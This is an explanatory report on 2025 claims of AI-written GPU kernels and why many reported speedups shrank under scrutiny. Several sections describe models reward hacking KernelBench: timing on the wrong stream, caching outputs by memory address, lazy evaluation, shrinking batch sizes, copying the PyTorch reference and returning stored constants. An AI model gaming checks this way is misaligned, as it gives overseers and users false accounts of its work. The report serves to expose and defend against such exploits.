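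The fix makes the main stream wait for the other streams before the GPU reaches the end marker. The approach is sound, but the printed code waits only for streams on a list, so that list has to include every stream a kernel creates. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists computing on one stream while timing another as a known KernelBench exploit.

Repeating the measurements and checking them on a second GPU would not have caught the timing error. The training procedure in the corrected paper gives each kernel 30 minutes on its own GPU and runs it and PyTorch's version in random order, tens of thousands of times or more. A second GPU of the same type must reproduce any speedup above 3x to within 10%. These steps remove random noise, but a timer on the wrong stream misses the same work on every run, so the second GPU would reproduce the false figure. That also explains why the July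 results seemed to carry over so well to other hardware, with mean speedups between 13.9x and 19.0x on five other GPU models.

### The other exploits

The July paper listed two kinds of reward hacking, neither of which involved streams. In one, the model's code reduced settings such as the batch size to leave less to compute. A smaller batch would normally give a smaller output, and Li and colleagues don't explain how such kernels passed the output check. In the other, the code cached its results by the input's memory address and returned the cached result when that address came up again.

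Storing results makes a kernel look faster because a timing loop usually repeats the same input. Such a kernel should fail the correctness check, where the inputs change, and Li and colleagues had raised the number of random test inputs from KernelBench's 5 to 1,000. They say a few cases still passed because the stored output was close enough to the correct one, as would be expected on KernelBench tasks whose answer hardly depends on the input.

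GitHub users found a fourth exploit, lazy evaluation. In the printed example, the new code receives two matrices and returns an object that looks like a PyTorch array but contains only the two inputs. The multiplication happens when the harness compares the object with the right answer, after the timer has stopped. The repaired harness rejects anything that isn't an ordinary PyTorch array with its own memory on the GPU.

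Li and colleagues also tried to avoid rewarding such code during training. They write on their project page that they used DeepSeek R1 to check suspicious kernels against a database of more than 500 known tricks. They give its detection accuracy as over 60%, so it could have missed many. They also capped each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which limits the reward for one enormous speedup. In the paper, they justify the number by saying that a 1.5x speedup is already significant, but the formula applies it to standard deviations, not speedups. On the project page, they ask readers to report any further hacks they find.

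### CUDA graphs and settings on one side only

Some of the sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the page for Li and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers. The commenter wrote that a group of enthusiasts had tested some of the kernels and found "severe benchmarking errors and poor baselines" in every problem they looked at. Among other problems, the group pointed to the missing stream synchronization and to kernels that passed the correctness test with results from the warm-up runs but gave wrong answers afterwards.

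Another complaint was that the benchmark didn't clear the GPU's caches between runs. When a program repeats the same small calculation, its data may still be in fast memory, which makes the measured time shorter than it would be with fresh data. Both versions benefit, but not necessarily equally.

The complaints about baselines would apply even if the timing were accurate. Some of the new kernels used CUDA graphs or changed PyTorch's settings, while the PyTorch code they were compared with did neither. The commenter thought such features, which any PyTorch user can turn on, could usually explain speedups of up to about 3x. The commenter didn't name the settings, but TF32 is one that could make a large difference for large matrix multiplications.

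Li and colleagues provide a good illustration themselves, a 3.4x speedup on an LSTM, another network that works through a sequence step by step. The optimized code still calls PyTorch's own LSTM. It adds a CUDA graph, keeps the data contiguous in memory and reuses the same buffers. They measured the combinations of these three changes:

| Changes to the LSTM | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Contiguous memory, reused buffers or both, but no CUDA graph | 1.00x |
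| CUDA graph only | 2.77x |
| All three | 3.42x |

Someone running the original code would really gain 3.42x by switching. But a programmer could get 2.77x just by recording a CUDA graph, and against a baseline that had one, the remaining speedup would be about 1.23x. (The project page seems to print the wrong reference code for this example, because the two listings return different outputs.)

The commenter added that some solutions contained no new CUDA code and only called PyTorch functions. CUDA-L1's solution to the diagonal matrix task, for example, is a single line of ordinary PyTorch.

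The commenter tested five randomly chosen problems. After repairing the timing and removing CUDA graphs, special settings and other built-in features, they found speedups below 1.5x on all five. The sample is small, and the comment doesn't identify the tasks. Even if only 55% of all the kernels were below 1.5x, five random picks would all fall below it about 5% of the time. The result is compatible with the corrected median of 1.42x, but much harder to reconcile with the large typical speedup that a mean of 17.7x suggests.

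The commenter asked whether the latest code and paper had fixed the problems. The team answered that it had fixed the synchronization, added comparisons with torch.compile and CUDA graphs, and released the CUDA-graph versions of the KernelBench tasks. It didn't mention the caches or the PyTorch settings.

### The corrected results

Li and colleagues had Claude 4 write the CUDA-graph baselines, with up to ten attempts per task. It produced working ones for 229 of the 250. They count a kernel as faster only if its speedup exceeds 1.01x, a stricter rule than Sakana AI's, which counted ties. On an A100, the results are:

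| Baseline | Mean | Median | Slowest quarter at or below | Faster kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch eager | 3.12x | 1.42x | 1.17x | 226 of 250 |
| torch.compile, default mode | 2.77x | 1.72x | 1.14x | 203 of 250 |
| torch.compile, reduce-overhead mode | 2.88x | 1.67x | 1.13x | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA graph | 2.81x | 1.20x | 0.95x | 147 of 229 |

The choice of baseline hardly changes the mean speedup, but it does change the median. Against CUDA graphs, the median speedup is 20% instead of 42%, and at least a quarter of the kernels are slower than the baseline. For whole networks, the median gain over CUDA graphs is only 8%. On an H100, which the system wasn't trained for, the median gain over CUDA graphs is 4% across all tasks. Li and colleagues don't report speedups over the fastest of the four baselines on each task, which would be lower still on average.

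A few large speedups still raise the mean. The ten largest over eager account for 43% of the total, and the other 240 tasks average about 1.86x. The effect is even clearer on the H100, where the median is 1.32x. The team's Hugging Face post gave the H100 mean as 2.39x, while the corrected paper gives 3.85x, with a largest speedup of 368x. Without that result, the mean of the other 249 is again 2.39x. The paper doesn't identify the task or explain why its result changed.

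The 120x record on the A100 comes from a task whose correct answer is always zero. The PyTorch code runs a 3D convolution and a normalization, then sets every positive number to 0 and then every negative number to 0. When the limit for these replacements is zero, as it is here, CUDA-L1's solution skips the calculation and returns an array of 25.8 million zeros that it stored in advance. Skipping the calculation gave 29x by itself. Combining this with the stored zeros and other preparation raised the speedup to 120x, because the timed code had almost nothing left to do. Li and colleagues present this as a mathematical discovery that human programmers might overlook. Like the softmax shortcut, it is correct but useless in practice, and METR's filter for outputs close to zero would have removed the task.

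If the repaired timings are sound, training on speed still helped, and showing the model the scores of earlier kernels added a little more. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 earlier kernels and their scores but didn't train it, its median speedup over eager was 1.17x. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1.33x after the first two training stages and ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contrastive version reached 1.42x. The gain in the mean, from 2.41x to 3.12x, is larger but depends heavily on outliers like the zero kernel.

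Some of the old results remained after the revision, as they had after Sakana AI's. The corrected text still says the final system sped up 96% of the tasks, while the table beside it shows 90.4%. The Hugging Face entry still has the July abstract, which gives speedups of 17.7x and 449x, above a post from the team that gives 3.12x.

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2026. In the conference abstract, Li and colleagues report the corrected mean of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x, and they now call the improvement "significant" instead of "unprecedented". But conference reviewers rarely re-run experiments, and nobody outside the team seems to have published a re-run of the corrected kernels. The code is public, and repeating all 250 tasks against one baseline would take about 83 hours on a single A100, at the 20 minutes per task that Li and colleagues allowed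 for their final measurements.

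## Which other 2025 announcements depended on the baseline or the number format?

Most of the prominent announcements depended on one or the other. Stanford researchers announced kernels that beat PyTorch in FP32, but their FP16 matrix kernel ran at half PyTorch's speed. The startup Gimlet Labs reported an average gain of 87% on Apple chips, which fell to 22% on larger tasks. CUDA-L2, from the team behind CUDA-L1, beat NVIDIA's best-tuned library by 11.4% on average, but by almost nothing on the largest matrices.

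### Attention kernels from a 15-minute loop

In February 2025 NVIDIA engineers had DeepSeek R1 write kernels for attention, the central operation of the Transformer. A person wrote the first prompt, and the model answered with a kernel. A verifier program on an H100 then analyzed it and wrote the next prompt, and this loop continued for 15 minutes. *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* reports that the results beat skilled engineers' kernels "in some cases".

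The text of the post gives no speedup, number format or tolerance, and it includes a prompt but no finished kernel. The performance chart's caption mentions flex attention, according to a Chinese repost, 17aitech's *DeepSeek R1不编程就能生成GPU内核,比熟练工程师好,惊到了英伟达*. Flex attention is a PyTorch tool that turns a short description of an attention variant into a fused kernel. The function in NVIDIA's sample prompt has the form this tool expects, so flex attention was probably the baseline. If so, the model beat a general-purpose tool on particular variants, which is useful but less impressive than beating a kernel an engineer had tuned for the same variant.

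The prompt also contains some expert knowledge. It tells the model to multiply the position term by 1.44269504, which is the base-2 logarithm of e. Attention needs many exponentials, and GPUs compute powers of 2 faster than powers of e, so kernel programmers use the identity

$$e^x = 2^{1.4427\,x}$$

The engineers had therefore already chosen this optimization. They also asked for the "complete updated kernel code", which suggests the model was modifying an existing kernel.

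The post's most precise result is that the loop produced numerically correct kernels for 100% of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks and 96% of Level 2. This doesn't show the kernels were fast, since many of Sakana AI's first translations were correct but slower than PyTorch. Without the kernels and the timing code, outsiders couldn't repeat NVIDIA's comparison, and nobody seems to have done so.

### FP16 arithmetic in an FP32 task

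In May the lab that created KernelBench announced results it hadn't planned to release so soon. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* presents five kernels that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to write. In each round, the models first described optimization ideas in plain English, then wrote several kernels for each idea. The lab enlarged the tasks to make launch overhead negligible, and timed the kernels on an L40S, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU:

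| Operation | Format of the task | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | FP32 | 1.01x |
| Softmax | FP32 | 1.12x |
| Convolution | FP32 | 1.80x |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | FP32 | 2.90x (1.89x over torch.compile) |
| Layer normalization | FP32 | 4.84x |
| Matrix multiplication | FP16 | 0.52x |
| Attention | FP16 | 0.09x |

The lab lists the last two rows as unfinished work. It says that FP32 is less common in current AI work and often less optimized on recent chips, which may explain why PyTorch was easier to beat there. This limits the claim considerably, because large language models spend most of their time on 16-bit matrix multiplication and attention, where the generated kernels took about 2 and 11 times as long as PyTorch's, respectively.

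At least one of the FP32 kernels did its multiplications in FP16. The lab published the code of the convolution kernel, which accepts only FP32 inputs and returns FP32 outputs. The kernel rounds every input and weight to FP16, multiplies them on the Tensor Cores, and adds the products in FP32. The lab said openly that it allowed this because KernelBench's tolerance makes lower-precision solutions valid.

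According to the lab's log, the number format changed during the search. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds and the first generated kernel took 7.02. Switching to FP16 Tensor Cores in round 2 reduced the time to 3.46. In round 4 the researchers themselves suggested an approach and supplied a matrix kernel from an earlier search. The idea for round 11 was to drop a "hi/lo decomposition" if the loss of accuracy was acceptable. The decomposition presumably split each FP32 number into an FP16 number and an FP16 remainder, which preserves more digits but requires extra multiplications. The final kernel has no such split and took 0.795 milliseconds.

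The format probably doesn't explain the whole 1.80x. This convolution needs about 21 billion arithmetic operations, so PyTorch was running at 15 trillion per second, roughly a sixth of the L40S's FP32 peak. Even a kernel limited to FP32 had room to improve. PyTorch also allows TF32 for convolutions by default, so unless the lab changed that setting, the "FP32" baseline may have been about as inaccurate as the new kernel. Timing PyTorch's FP16 convolution would have helped show how much of the gain came from better code and how much from the format.

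Readers on the forum Hacker News objected to the comparison soon after the post appeared. In the thread, reproduced on the site frontpage, a user called ekelsen called 0.01 a huge tolerance that let FP16 operations replace an FP32 kernel. Another user, creato, argued that a kernel with FP16 accuracy should have an FP16 baseline. AlotOfReading found the lower precision in only a couple of places in the released code, including the matrix multiplication, while the softmax kernel was ordinary FP32.

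The user threeducks re-ran the matrix kernel on a laptop GPU, an RTX 3060, where it reached 72% of PyTorch's speed. That doesn't refute the lab's 1.01x on an L40S, since kernels tuned for one chip often do worse on another, but it shows that the speedup depended on the hardware. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1, threeducks measured a mean squared error of about 0.056 and called the FP32 label misleading.

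Judging by the size of this error, the kernel probably converted its results to FP16 at some point, even though the task was in FP32. Each entry of the product is a sum of 4,096 numbers that average 0.25, so it comes to about 1,024. FP16 numbers are 0.5 apart just below 1,024 and 1 apart just above it, so rounding every finished entry to FP16 would produce a mean squared error of about 0.052, close to what threeducks measured. Rounding only the inputs would produce an error more than a thousand times smaller.

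A former NVIDIA engineer with the username david-gpu suspected a different weakness in the baseline. NVIDIA's neural network library, cuDNN, contains many kernels for the same operation and has to choose one quickly. A kernel found by searching at one fixed size may be faster only because cuDNN chose a slow one for that size. The low speed of PyTorch's convolution fits this explanation, though david-gpu called the explanation a guess.

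### How a tolerance of 0.01 admits FP16

KernelBench allows every output an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. Rounding a number of ordinary size to FP16 changes it by at most 1 part in 2,048, or about 0.05%, so the tolerance is about twenty times larger than the rounding error of a single number. Long sums are more complicated because both the rounding errors and the numbers being added partly cancel.

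Each output of Stanford's convolution adds up 363 products. With standard normal inputs and PyTorch's usual starting weights, rounding to FP16 has these typical effects, compared here with two matrix products whose sums have 4,096 terms:

| Calculation | Typical output | Typical error from FP16 inputs | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's convolution | 0.6 | 0.0002 | at least 0.01 |
| Matrices of numbers from 0 to 1 | 1,024 | 0.006 | about 10 |
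| Matrices of standard normal numbers | 64 | 0.02 | 0.65, but only 0.01 near zero |

The convolution passes easily, since even outputs near zero are allowed to be off by around 60 times the typical error. threeducks's matrices also pass easily, since the larger error threeducks measured, about 0.24 per entry after taking the square root, was less than 1/40 of the limit.

The tolerance is harder to meet when the task is to multiply standard normal matrices. Positive and negative terms cancel, so some entries are close to zero, but the rounding errors don't shrink with them. Roughly 1% of the entries would miss the tolerance, and one miss is enough for the kernel to fail. So the same tolerance can be very loose for one task and fairly strict for another, depending on the inputs.

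Random inputs can hide bad arithmetic in another way. A Hacker News user called FL33TW00D tried to replicate the layer-normalization kernel, which had the largest speedup of the five, and found it numerically unstable. The lab had tested it only on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. FL33TW00D blamed cancellation, the loss of digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The usual cause in layer normalization is this shortcut for the variance:

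$$\text{variance} = \text{mean}(x^2) - \text{mean}(x)^2$$

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic and lets a kernel read the data only once. But if the inputs have a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1, the two terms are 100,000,001 and 100,000,000. FP32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the true variance of 1 disappears in the subtraction. With a mean of 0, the second term is almost zero and the subtraction loses no digits.

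FL33TW00D later noted that the lab had generated a stable replacement and praised the work. The thread doesn't give the replacement's speed, so the 4.84x figure should apply only to the original kernel.

### Small tasks on Apple chips

Gimlet Labs tested whether language models could also write kernels in Metal, Apple's language for programming its GPUs. *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* initially reported that the generated kernels were 87% faster than PyTorch on average. Gimlet gave 215 KernelBench tasks to eight models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI and kept the fastest kernel for each task. It ran the tests on a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip.

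Gimlet's baseline was PyTorch eager, since torch.compile didn't yet fully support Metal. Gimlet used KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 but tested 100 random inputs instead of 5. The 1.87x speedup is a geometric mean that counts every failed or slower kernel as 1x.

The original post already contained signs that this average was too high, including a median of only 1.35x. Some kernels measured 10 to 100 times faster, and Gimlet expected that noise from timing small kernels had inflated those figures. Leaving out every speedup of 10x or more lowered the mean to 1.5x. If the excluded results averaged 20x, about 18 of the 215 tasks accounted for the difference.

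Picking the fastest of many kernels can produce an apparent speedup from noise alone. If 20 kernels are all as fast as PyTorch and each timing is typically off by 5%, the fastest of the 20 will appear about 9% faster than PyTorch on average. Counting slower results as 1x removes the errors that make kernels look slower. Timing the winners again would correct this, but Gimlet doesn't mention doing so.

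Gimlet later repeated the experiment on KernelBench v0.1, whose larger inputs make launch overhead less important. In a November 2025 update, it reports a speedup of 1.22x (1.24x in the summary at the top of the same post) and calls the new results its most accurate. The new gain is a quarter of the original. Gimlet left the old results online beside an explanation, which makes its correction much easier to follow than Sakana AI's.

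Two of the post's showcase examples are also doubtful. Gimlet reports that GPT-5 sped up Mamba 2, a type of neural network for sequences, by 4.65x, mainly by fusing kernels. The printed code does define several Metal kernels, but it never runs them. The functions that should start them return empty arrays, and the program uses ordinary PyTorch operations instead. A comment in the code says as much. The speedup could still be real, because the new version arranges the PyTorch operations differently, but Metal kernels can't have caused it. (The post also prints the wrong network as the original code for this example.)

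In the other example, DeepSeek R1 made an attention block for images more than 18 times faster. The printed version leaves the attention to PyTorch and replaces only the addition and layer normalization that follow. For this to produce an 18x speedup, those two steps would have to account for at least 94% of the original running time. They process about 4.2 million numbers, while the attention step computes 2.1 billion scores, so they can't have taken anywhere near that share. The rest of the reported speedup must have come from something else, perhaps a change in the data's memory layout or a measurement error.

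A PyTorch developer, posting on Hacker News as formalsystem, ran this example on an older M1 Pro and found that the two versions took almost the same time. Their numerical results didn't match well, and formalsystem suspected that the tolerance was too loose. The developer asked for all the kernels and the exact timing code, because such results were almost impossible to verify without them. Gimlet agreed that outsiders should be able to evaluate such results and promised to follow up.

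Gimlet was stricter than some other teams about trivial tasks. In one of them, the answer was always zero, and o3 used this to produce a speedup of over 9,000x. The same calculation gave CUDA-L1 its corrected record of 120x. Gimlet praised the trick but excluded this task and three others from its averages. In her conference talk *AI Kernel Generation* (2025), Gimlet's co-founder Natalie Serrino included a 71,000x case in the list of exclusions. The task was to limit numbers to the range from −1 to 1, but all the test inputs were already in that range, so the model returned them unchanged.

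Serrino reported an average gain of 24–25% on v0.1 and said a generated matrix multiplication kernel had been much slower than the baseline. She also described a vision model that the system made twice as fast just by replacing an old attention module with PyTorch's faster one, a change she called trivial.

Gimlet Labs chose a better baseline for NVIDIA chips. Its *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100* compares each kernel with eager or torch.compile, whichever is faster, and still reports a speedup of about 1.8x. But the result comes from the original KernelBench, so the small tasks that inflated the Apple figure may have inflated this one too. One example gains speed by "enabling tensor cores" in an FP32 task, which normally means rounding the inputs to TF32.

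Gimlet published the timing code this time. The code clears the cache between runs and measures time in three ways. However, the published correctness check uses a single set of inputs and runs PyTorch's version first, so the memory fault in Sakana AI's harness could occur here too. Gimlet may have used a stricter check during the search. Nobody outside Gimlet seems to have published a re-run of these H100 results.

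### A ban on copying PyTorch

A model can also score well on KernelBench by returning the PyTorch code it was given, because the copy is always correct and has a speedup of 1.0x. QwQ-32B, the open model from which Cognition AI trained Kevin-32B, had a mean speedup of only 0.53x over PyTorch eager, and 56% of its kernels were correct. *Kevin* (2025) describes a training method in which the model revises its kernels over several turns. Training raised the mean speedup to 1.10x and the share of correct kernels to 82%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a mean speedup of 0.78x.

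Copying would therefore have nearly doubled the original model's mean speedup without any new CUDA code. In its May 2025 announcement, Cognition described three versions of the trick from experiments with smaller models. Some answers copied the reference directly, some inherited its code through Python's class system, and some wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. Cognition responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators or contained no CUDA kernel.

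This rule makes the 1.10x a better measure of kernel writing. Gimlet's Mamba 2 code, which contains kernels but computes everything with PyTorch, would presumably break it, as would CUDA-L1's one-line solution to the diagonal matrix task. But the rule is too strict for someone who only wants a faster program, since calling PyTorch's own matrix multiplication is often the best choice.

The mean also doesn't show how fast the correct kernels were. If a failed kernel counts as 0x, the correct ones averaged about 0.95x before training and 1.34x afterwards. Most of the improvement in the mean from 0.53x to 1.10x would then come in similar parts from more kernels being correct and from the correct ones being faster.

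The ban doesn't close KernelBench's other loopholes, such as constant answers and lower precision. Cognition released the model's weights, so outsiders can generate new kernels with it and time them. The mean speedup of 1.10x over eager is modest enough to be plausible, but nobody seems to have independently repeated that exact measurement.

### Beating a tuned library by 11%

In December the DeepReinforce team followed CUDA-L1 with a system for matrix multiplication, the operation on which most earlier AI-written kernels had failed. Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *CUDA-L2* that their kernels multiply 16-bit matrices faster than NVIDIA's own libraries on an A100. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix involves three dimensions, M, N and K. The team picked ten sizes from 64 to 16,384 for each dimension, which gives 1,000 combinations, or shapes, and trained its model to write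 a kernel for each shape.

They compared the kernels with a series of increasingly strong baselines. The first was PyTorch's matrix multiplication and the second was cuBLAS. The other two used cuBLASLt, a version of the library that gives programmers more control over which algorithm it runs:

| Baseline | Mean gain | Median gain | Shapes on which CUDA-L2 was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 22.0% | 19.2% | 902 of 1,000 |
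| cuBLAS, better of two memory layouts | 19.2% | 16.4% | 878 |
| cuBLASLt, recommended algorithm | 16.8% | 15.3% | 913 |
| cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 algorithms | 11.4% | 11.2% | 793 |

Trying up to 100 of NVIDIA's algorithms on each shape reduced the gain over PyTorch by almost half. This baseline is much fairer than the ones most teams used, because it includes a search like the AI system's. The mean and median are nearly equal, so a few huge outliers can't explain the result.

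The gain is around 40% for the smallest matrices and close to zero for the largest, which already keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. A simple average gives every shape equal weight, even though larger matrices require more arithmetic. If a program multiplied each of the 1,000 shapes once, the 27 shapes with all three dimensions at 8,192 or more would account for 55% of the arithmetic. The speedup for these is about 1.0x, so the total time saved would be well below 11.4%.

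Matrix kernels split the output into tiles, and programmers usually choose a tile height that divides the matrix evenly. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, CUDA-L2's search chose a height of 160, which doesn't divide evenly, so it added 128 rows of zeros. The extra rows increased the work by about 1.6%, but the kernel was 15.2% faster than one of the tuned NVIDIA baselines. With the conventional height of 128, it was only 0.4% faster.

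Fixed shapes are a limitation, though. A program that pads two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices to the next available size, 8,192, must do 4.4 times as much work to multiply them, far more than an 11% gain can offset. *CUDA-L2 by ornith-ai*, an outside summary of the project by SourcePulse, lists a denser set of shapes among the team's plans and warns that the kernels may not perform as well on other GPUs.

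According to the same summary, the released kernels support only 16-bit accumulators. An accumulator holds the running sum while a kernel adds up products. PyTorch keeps this sum in 32 bits by default, even for 16-bit inputs, because long sums lose digits quickly in FP16. Just above 2,048, for example, FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A 32-bit accumulator is safer, as PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains, although accumulators with fewer bits need simpler and cheaper circuits. On an A100, the Tensor Cores have the same peak rate with 16-bit and 32-bit accumulators, but a 16-bit accumulator takes up half as much of the chip's fastest memory, which leaves room for larger tiles.

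The 22% gain over PyTorch may therefore come partly from less precise sums. The comparison with cuBLASLt is at equal precision only if cuBLASLt also used 16-bit accumulators. Su and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it did. They reject any kernel whose largest error exceeds the largest difference between the outputs of NVIDIA's own kernels. If all of NVIDIA's kernels had used 32-bit sums, their outputs would have been nearly identical, and kernels with 16-bit sums should have failed on long sums of ordinary random numbers.

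Their other correctness test uses matrices of zeros and ones and requires an exact match, so it is good at catching missing or repeated terms that a tolerance of 0.01 might let through. It ignores results above 2,048, where FP16 can no longer represent every whole number. Below that limit, 16-bit and 32-bit accumulators are both exact, so the test can't distinguish them.

Su and colleagues also closed two of CUDA-L1's loopholes by forbidding extra streams and accepting only CUDA source files, which rules out Python's lazy evaluation. They posted the paper on 2 December 2025 and revised it ten days later. The kernels are public, so anyone with an A100 can test the claim, but no independent re-run of all 1,000 shapes seems to have appeared.

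### A gain measured in production

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best. Google DeepMind applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% cut in training time are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A 23% speedup removes roughly 19% of the kernel's time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. The 1% is small compared with the speedups in other announcements, but it measures time saved over an entire training run, which none of the KernelBench results do.

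The baseline was a set of rules Google's engineers wrote for choosing tile sizes. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules using half of the matrix shapes collected from real users of the kernel, and Google DeepMind tested them on the other half. This guards against optimizing for one fixed shape. Changing the tile sizes doesn't change the multiplication, so the gain doesn't come from switching to a shorter number format.

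Google DeepMind also reported a 32% speedup for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs, for one configuration that mattered to the company. Outsiders can't re-run either comparison because the original kernels, workloads and training system are internal to Google. Google uses the code in production, so it has a strong reason to make sure the code works, but readers still have to trust its measurements.

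### The claims side by side

Gimlet's Apple result shrank when the company repeated the test on better tasks. Stanford's FP32 figures hold for the L40S, except that the layer-normalization kernel was unstable, but they don't carry over to FP16. Nobody has corrected the figures for Kevin-32B, CUDA-L2 and AlphaEvolve, though no outside team seems to have confirmed them. NVIDIA's February claim is too vague to test.

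| Announcement | Claim | Chip | Baseline | Precision and tolerance | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, attention | better than engineers' kernels in some cases | H100 | probably flex attention | not given in the text | no, without the kernels and timing code |
| Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab | 1.01x to 4.84x | L40S | PyTorch in FP32 | some FP16 arithmetic; 0.01 | yes; readers found reduced precision and an unstable kernel |
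| Gimlet Labs, Metal | 1.87x, later 1.22x | M4 Max | PyTorch eager | FP32 tasks; 0.01 | only the printed examples; one showed no speedup on an M1 Pro |
| Gimlet Labs, CUDA | about 1.8x | H100 | faster of eager and torch.compile | FP32 tasks, Tensor Cores in at least one; 0.01 | partly, with the published timing code |
| *Kevin* | 1.10x | NVIDIA GPU | PyTorch eager | KernelBench's FP32 tasks and output check | yes, with the released model |
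| Su and colleagues | 1.11x | A100 | cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 algorithms | FP16 with 16-bit sums; error no larger than the spread among NVIDIA's kernels | yes, with the released kernels |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini training | 1.23x for one kernel, 1% less training time | TPU | Google's hand-written tiling rules | same arithmetic, different tiles | no |

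## How can an outsider check a speedup claim, and what have later checks found?

An outsider can reject the most extreme claims with a few lines of arithmetic, because a kernel can't run faster than the chip can multiply numbers or move data. Checking smaller claims requires running the code, choosing a fair baseline, changing the inputs and reading the kernel to see what it does. Researchers ran checks like these in 2026. In one study, the best model's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. In another, about 30% of the improvements didn't carry over to settings not measured during the search. Other gains held up, including some against strong competition.

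### The hardware limit

Every operation needs a certain amount of arithmetic and a certain amount of memory traffic. A GPU can do both at once, so the shortest possible time is the longer of the two:

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), or about 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second. Reading both inputs once and writing the output once moves about 100 million bytes, which takes only 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If someone reports a time below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. Real kernels never keep every circuit constantly busy, so the lab advises looking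 harder even at times close to the limit.

An outsider can do this check without a GPU or any code, but needs to know the task size, the number format, the chip and the running time in milliseconds. Many announcements give only a speedup ratio, so the outsider has to estimate how long the baseline took.

### Testing the 147x claim

Sakana AI claimed its record 147x speedup on a task that multiplies two lower-triangular FP32 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Its archive also has timings for two smaller products, each with an eighth of the arithmetic of a full 4,096-by-4,096 product. PyTorch took 0.43 milliseconds for the first, a standard multiplication. For the second, a transposed one, the best kernel took 2.29 milliseconds at 0.15x PyTorch's speed, so PyTorch took about 0.34. Multiplying these PyTorch times by eight gives a baseline of 2.7 to 3.4 milliseconds for the record task. At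 147x, the new kernel would have finished in roughly 0.02 milliseconds.

Moving three FP32 matrices of this size at 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes about 0.06 milliseconds, three times the runtime the claim implies. But half of each input is zeros that the kernel doesn't have to read, which lowers the minimum to 0.04 milliseconds. If the timing loop repeats the same inputs, part of them may also still be in the H100's 50-megabyte cache, which could save another 0.015 milliseconds. Memory traffic alone therefore makes the claim very doubtful but doesn't quite rule it out.

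The arithmetic limit is much harder to get around. The table assumes a baseline of 3.4 milliseconds, the more generous estimate, and no help from the cache:

| What the kernel does | Minimum for arithmetic | Minimum for memory | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product in FP32 | 2.05 ms | 0.06 ms | 1.7x |
| Skips the zeros, FP32 | 0.34 ms | 0.04 ms | 10x |
| Skips the zeros, TF32 | 0.046 ms | 0.04 ms | 74x |
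| Skips the zeros, 16-bit | 0.023 ms | 0.04 ms | 85x |

A kernel that computes in FP32, as the task does, can't exceed a speedup of about 10x. To get near 150x, a kernel would have to use a 16-bit format, run the Tensor Cores at their peak, read most of its inputs from the cache and skip writing the zeros in the output, and no real kernel does all of that.

The check depends on knowing how much work a task really requires, so it can't catch a kernel that returns a constant when the constant is correct. It also misses broken kernels whose speedups are plausible. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, by Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, describes two broken softmax kernels from the same experiments. One had a speedup of 283x and wrote only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated it because softmax consists mostly of memory traffic, which made 283x physically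 impossible. The other kernel applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows of 393,216. Its speedup was a believable 1.741x, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result.

### What each check can find

An outsider can check the arithmetic, but any further check depends on what the developer has published. Sakana AI had released its kernels, so main_horse could re-run one within hours. NVIDIA's attention post and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve announcement gave readers little to examine beyond the reported numbers.

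| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit | a kernel that skips most of a large task | modest false speedups, weak baselines |
| Repeating the developer's own test | noise and lucky timings | any fault built into the test |
| Timing with separate code | work on an unwatched stream, stored results, leftover memory if the new kernel runs first | lower precision, wasteful baselines |
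| Stronger baseline | gains available from a compiler or a PyTorch setting | wrong answers |
| Fresh inputs | stored answers, shortcuts for certain values, unstable formulas | answers that really are constant, most timing faults |
| Reading the code | kernels that never run, launch errors, changed formats | the actual speed, settings made elsewhere |

Separate timing code can catch faults such as a kernel returning stored results. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes speedups above 1,000x in early runs on a mixture-of-experts layer, a common part of large language models. After the first run, the kernel could return its earlier output instead of computing it again. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, counters this by copying the inputs and controlling memory allocation, so that a kernel can't identify an input by its address. It also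 overwrites a 256-megabyte buffer before each timed run to clear the cache.

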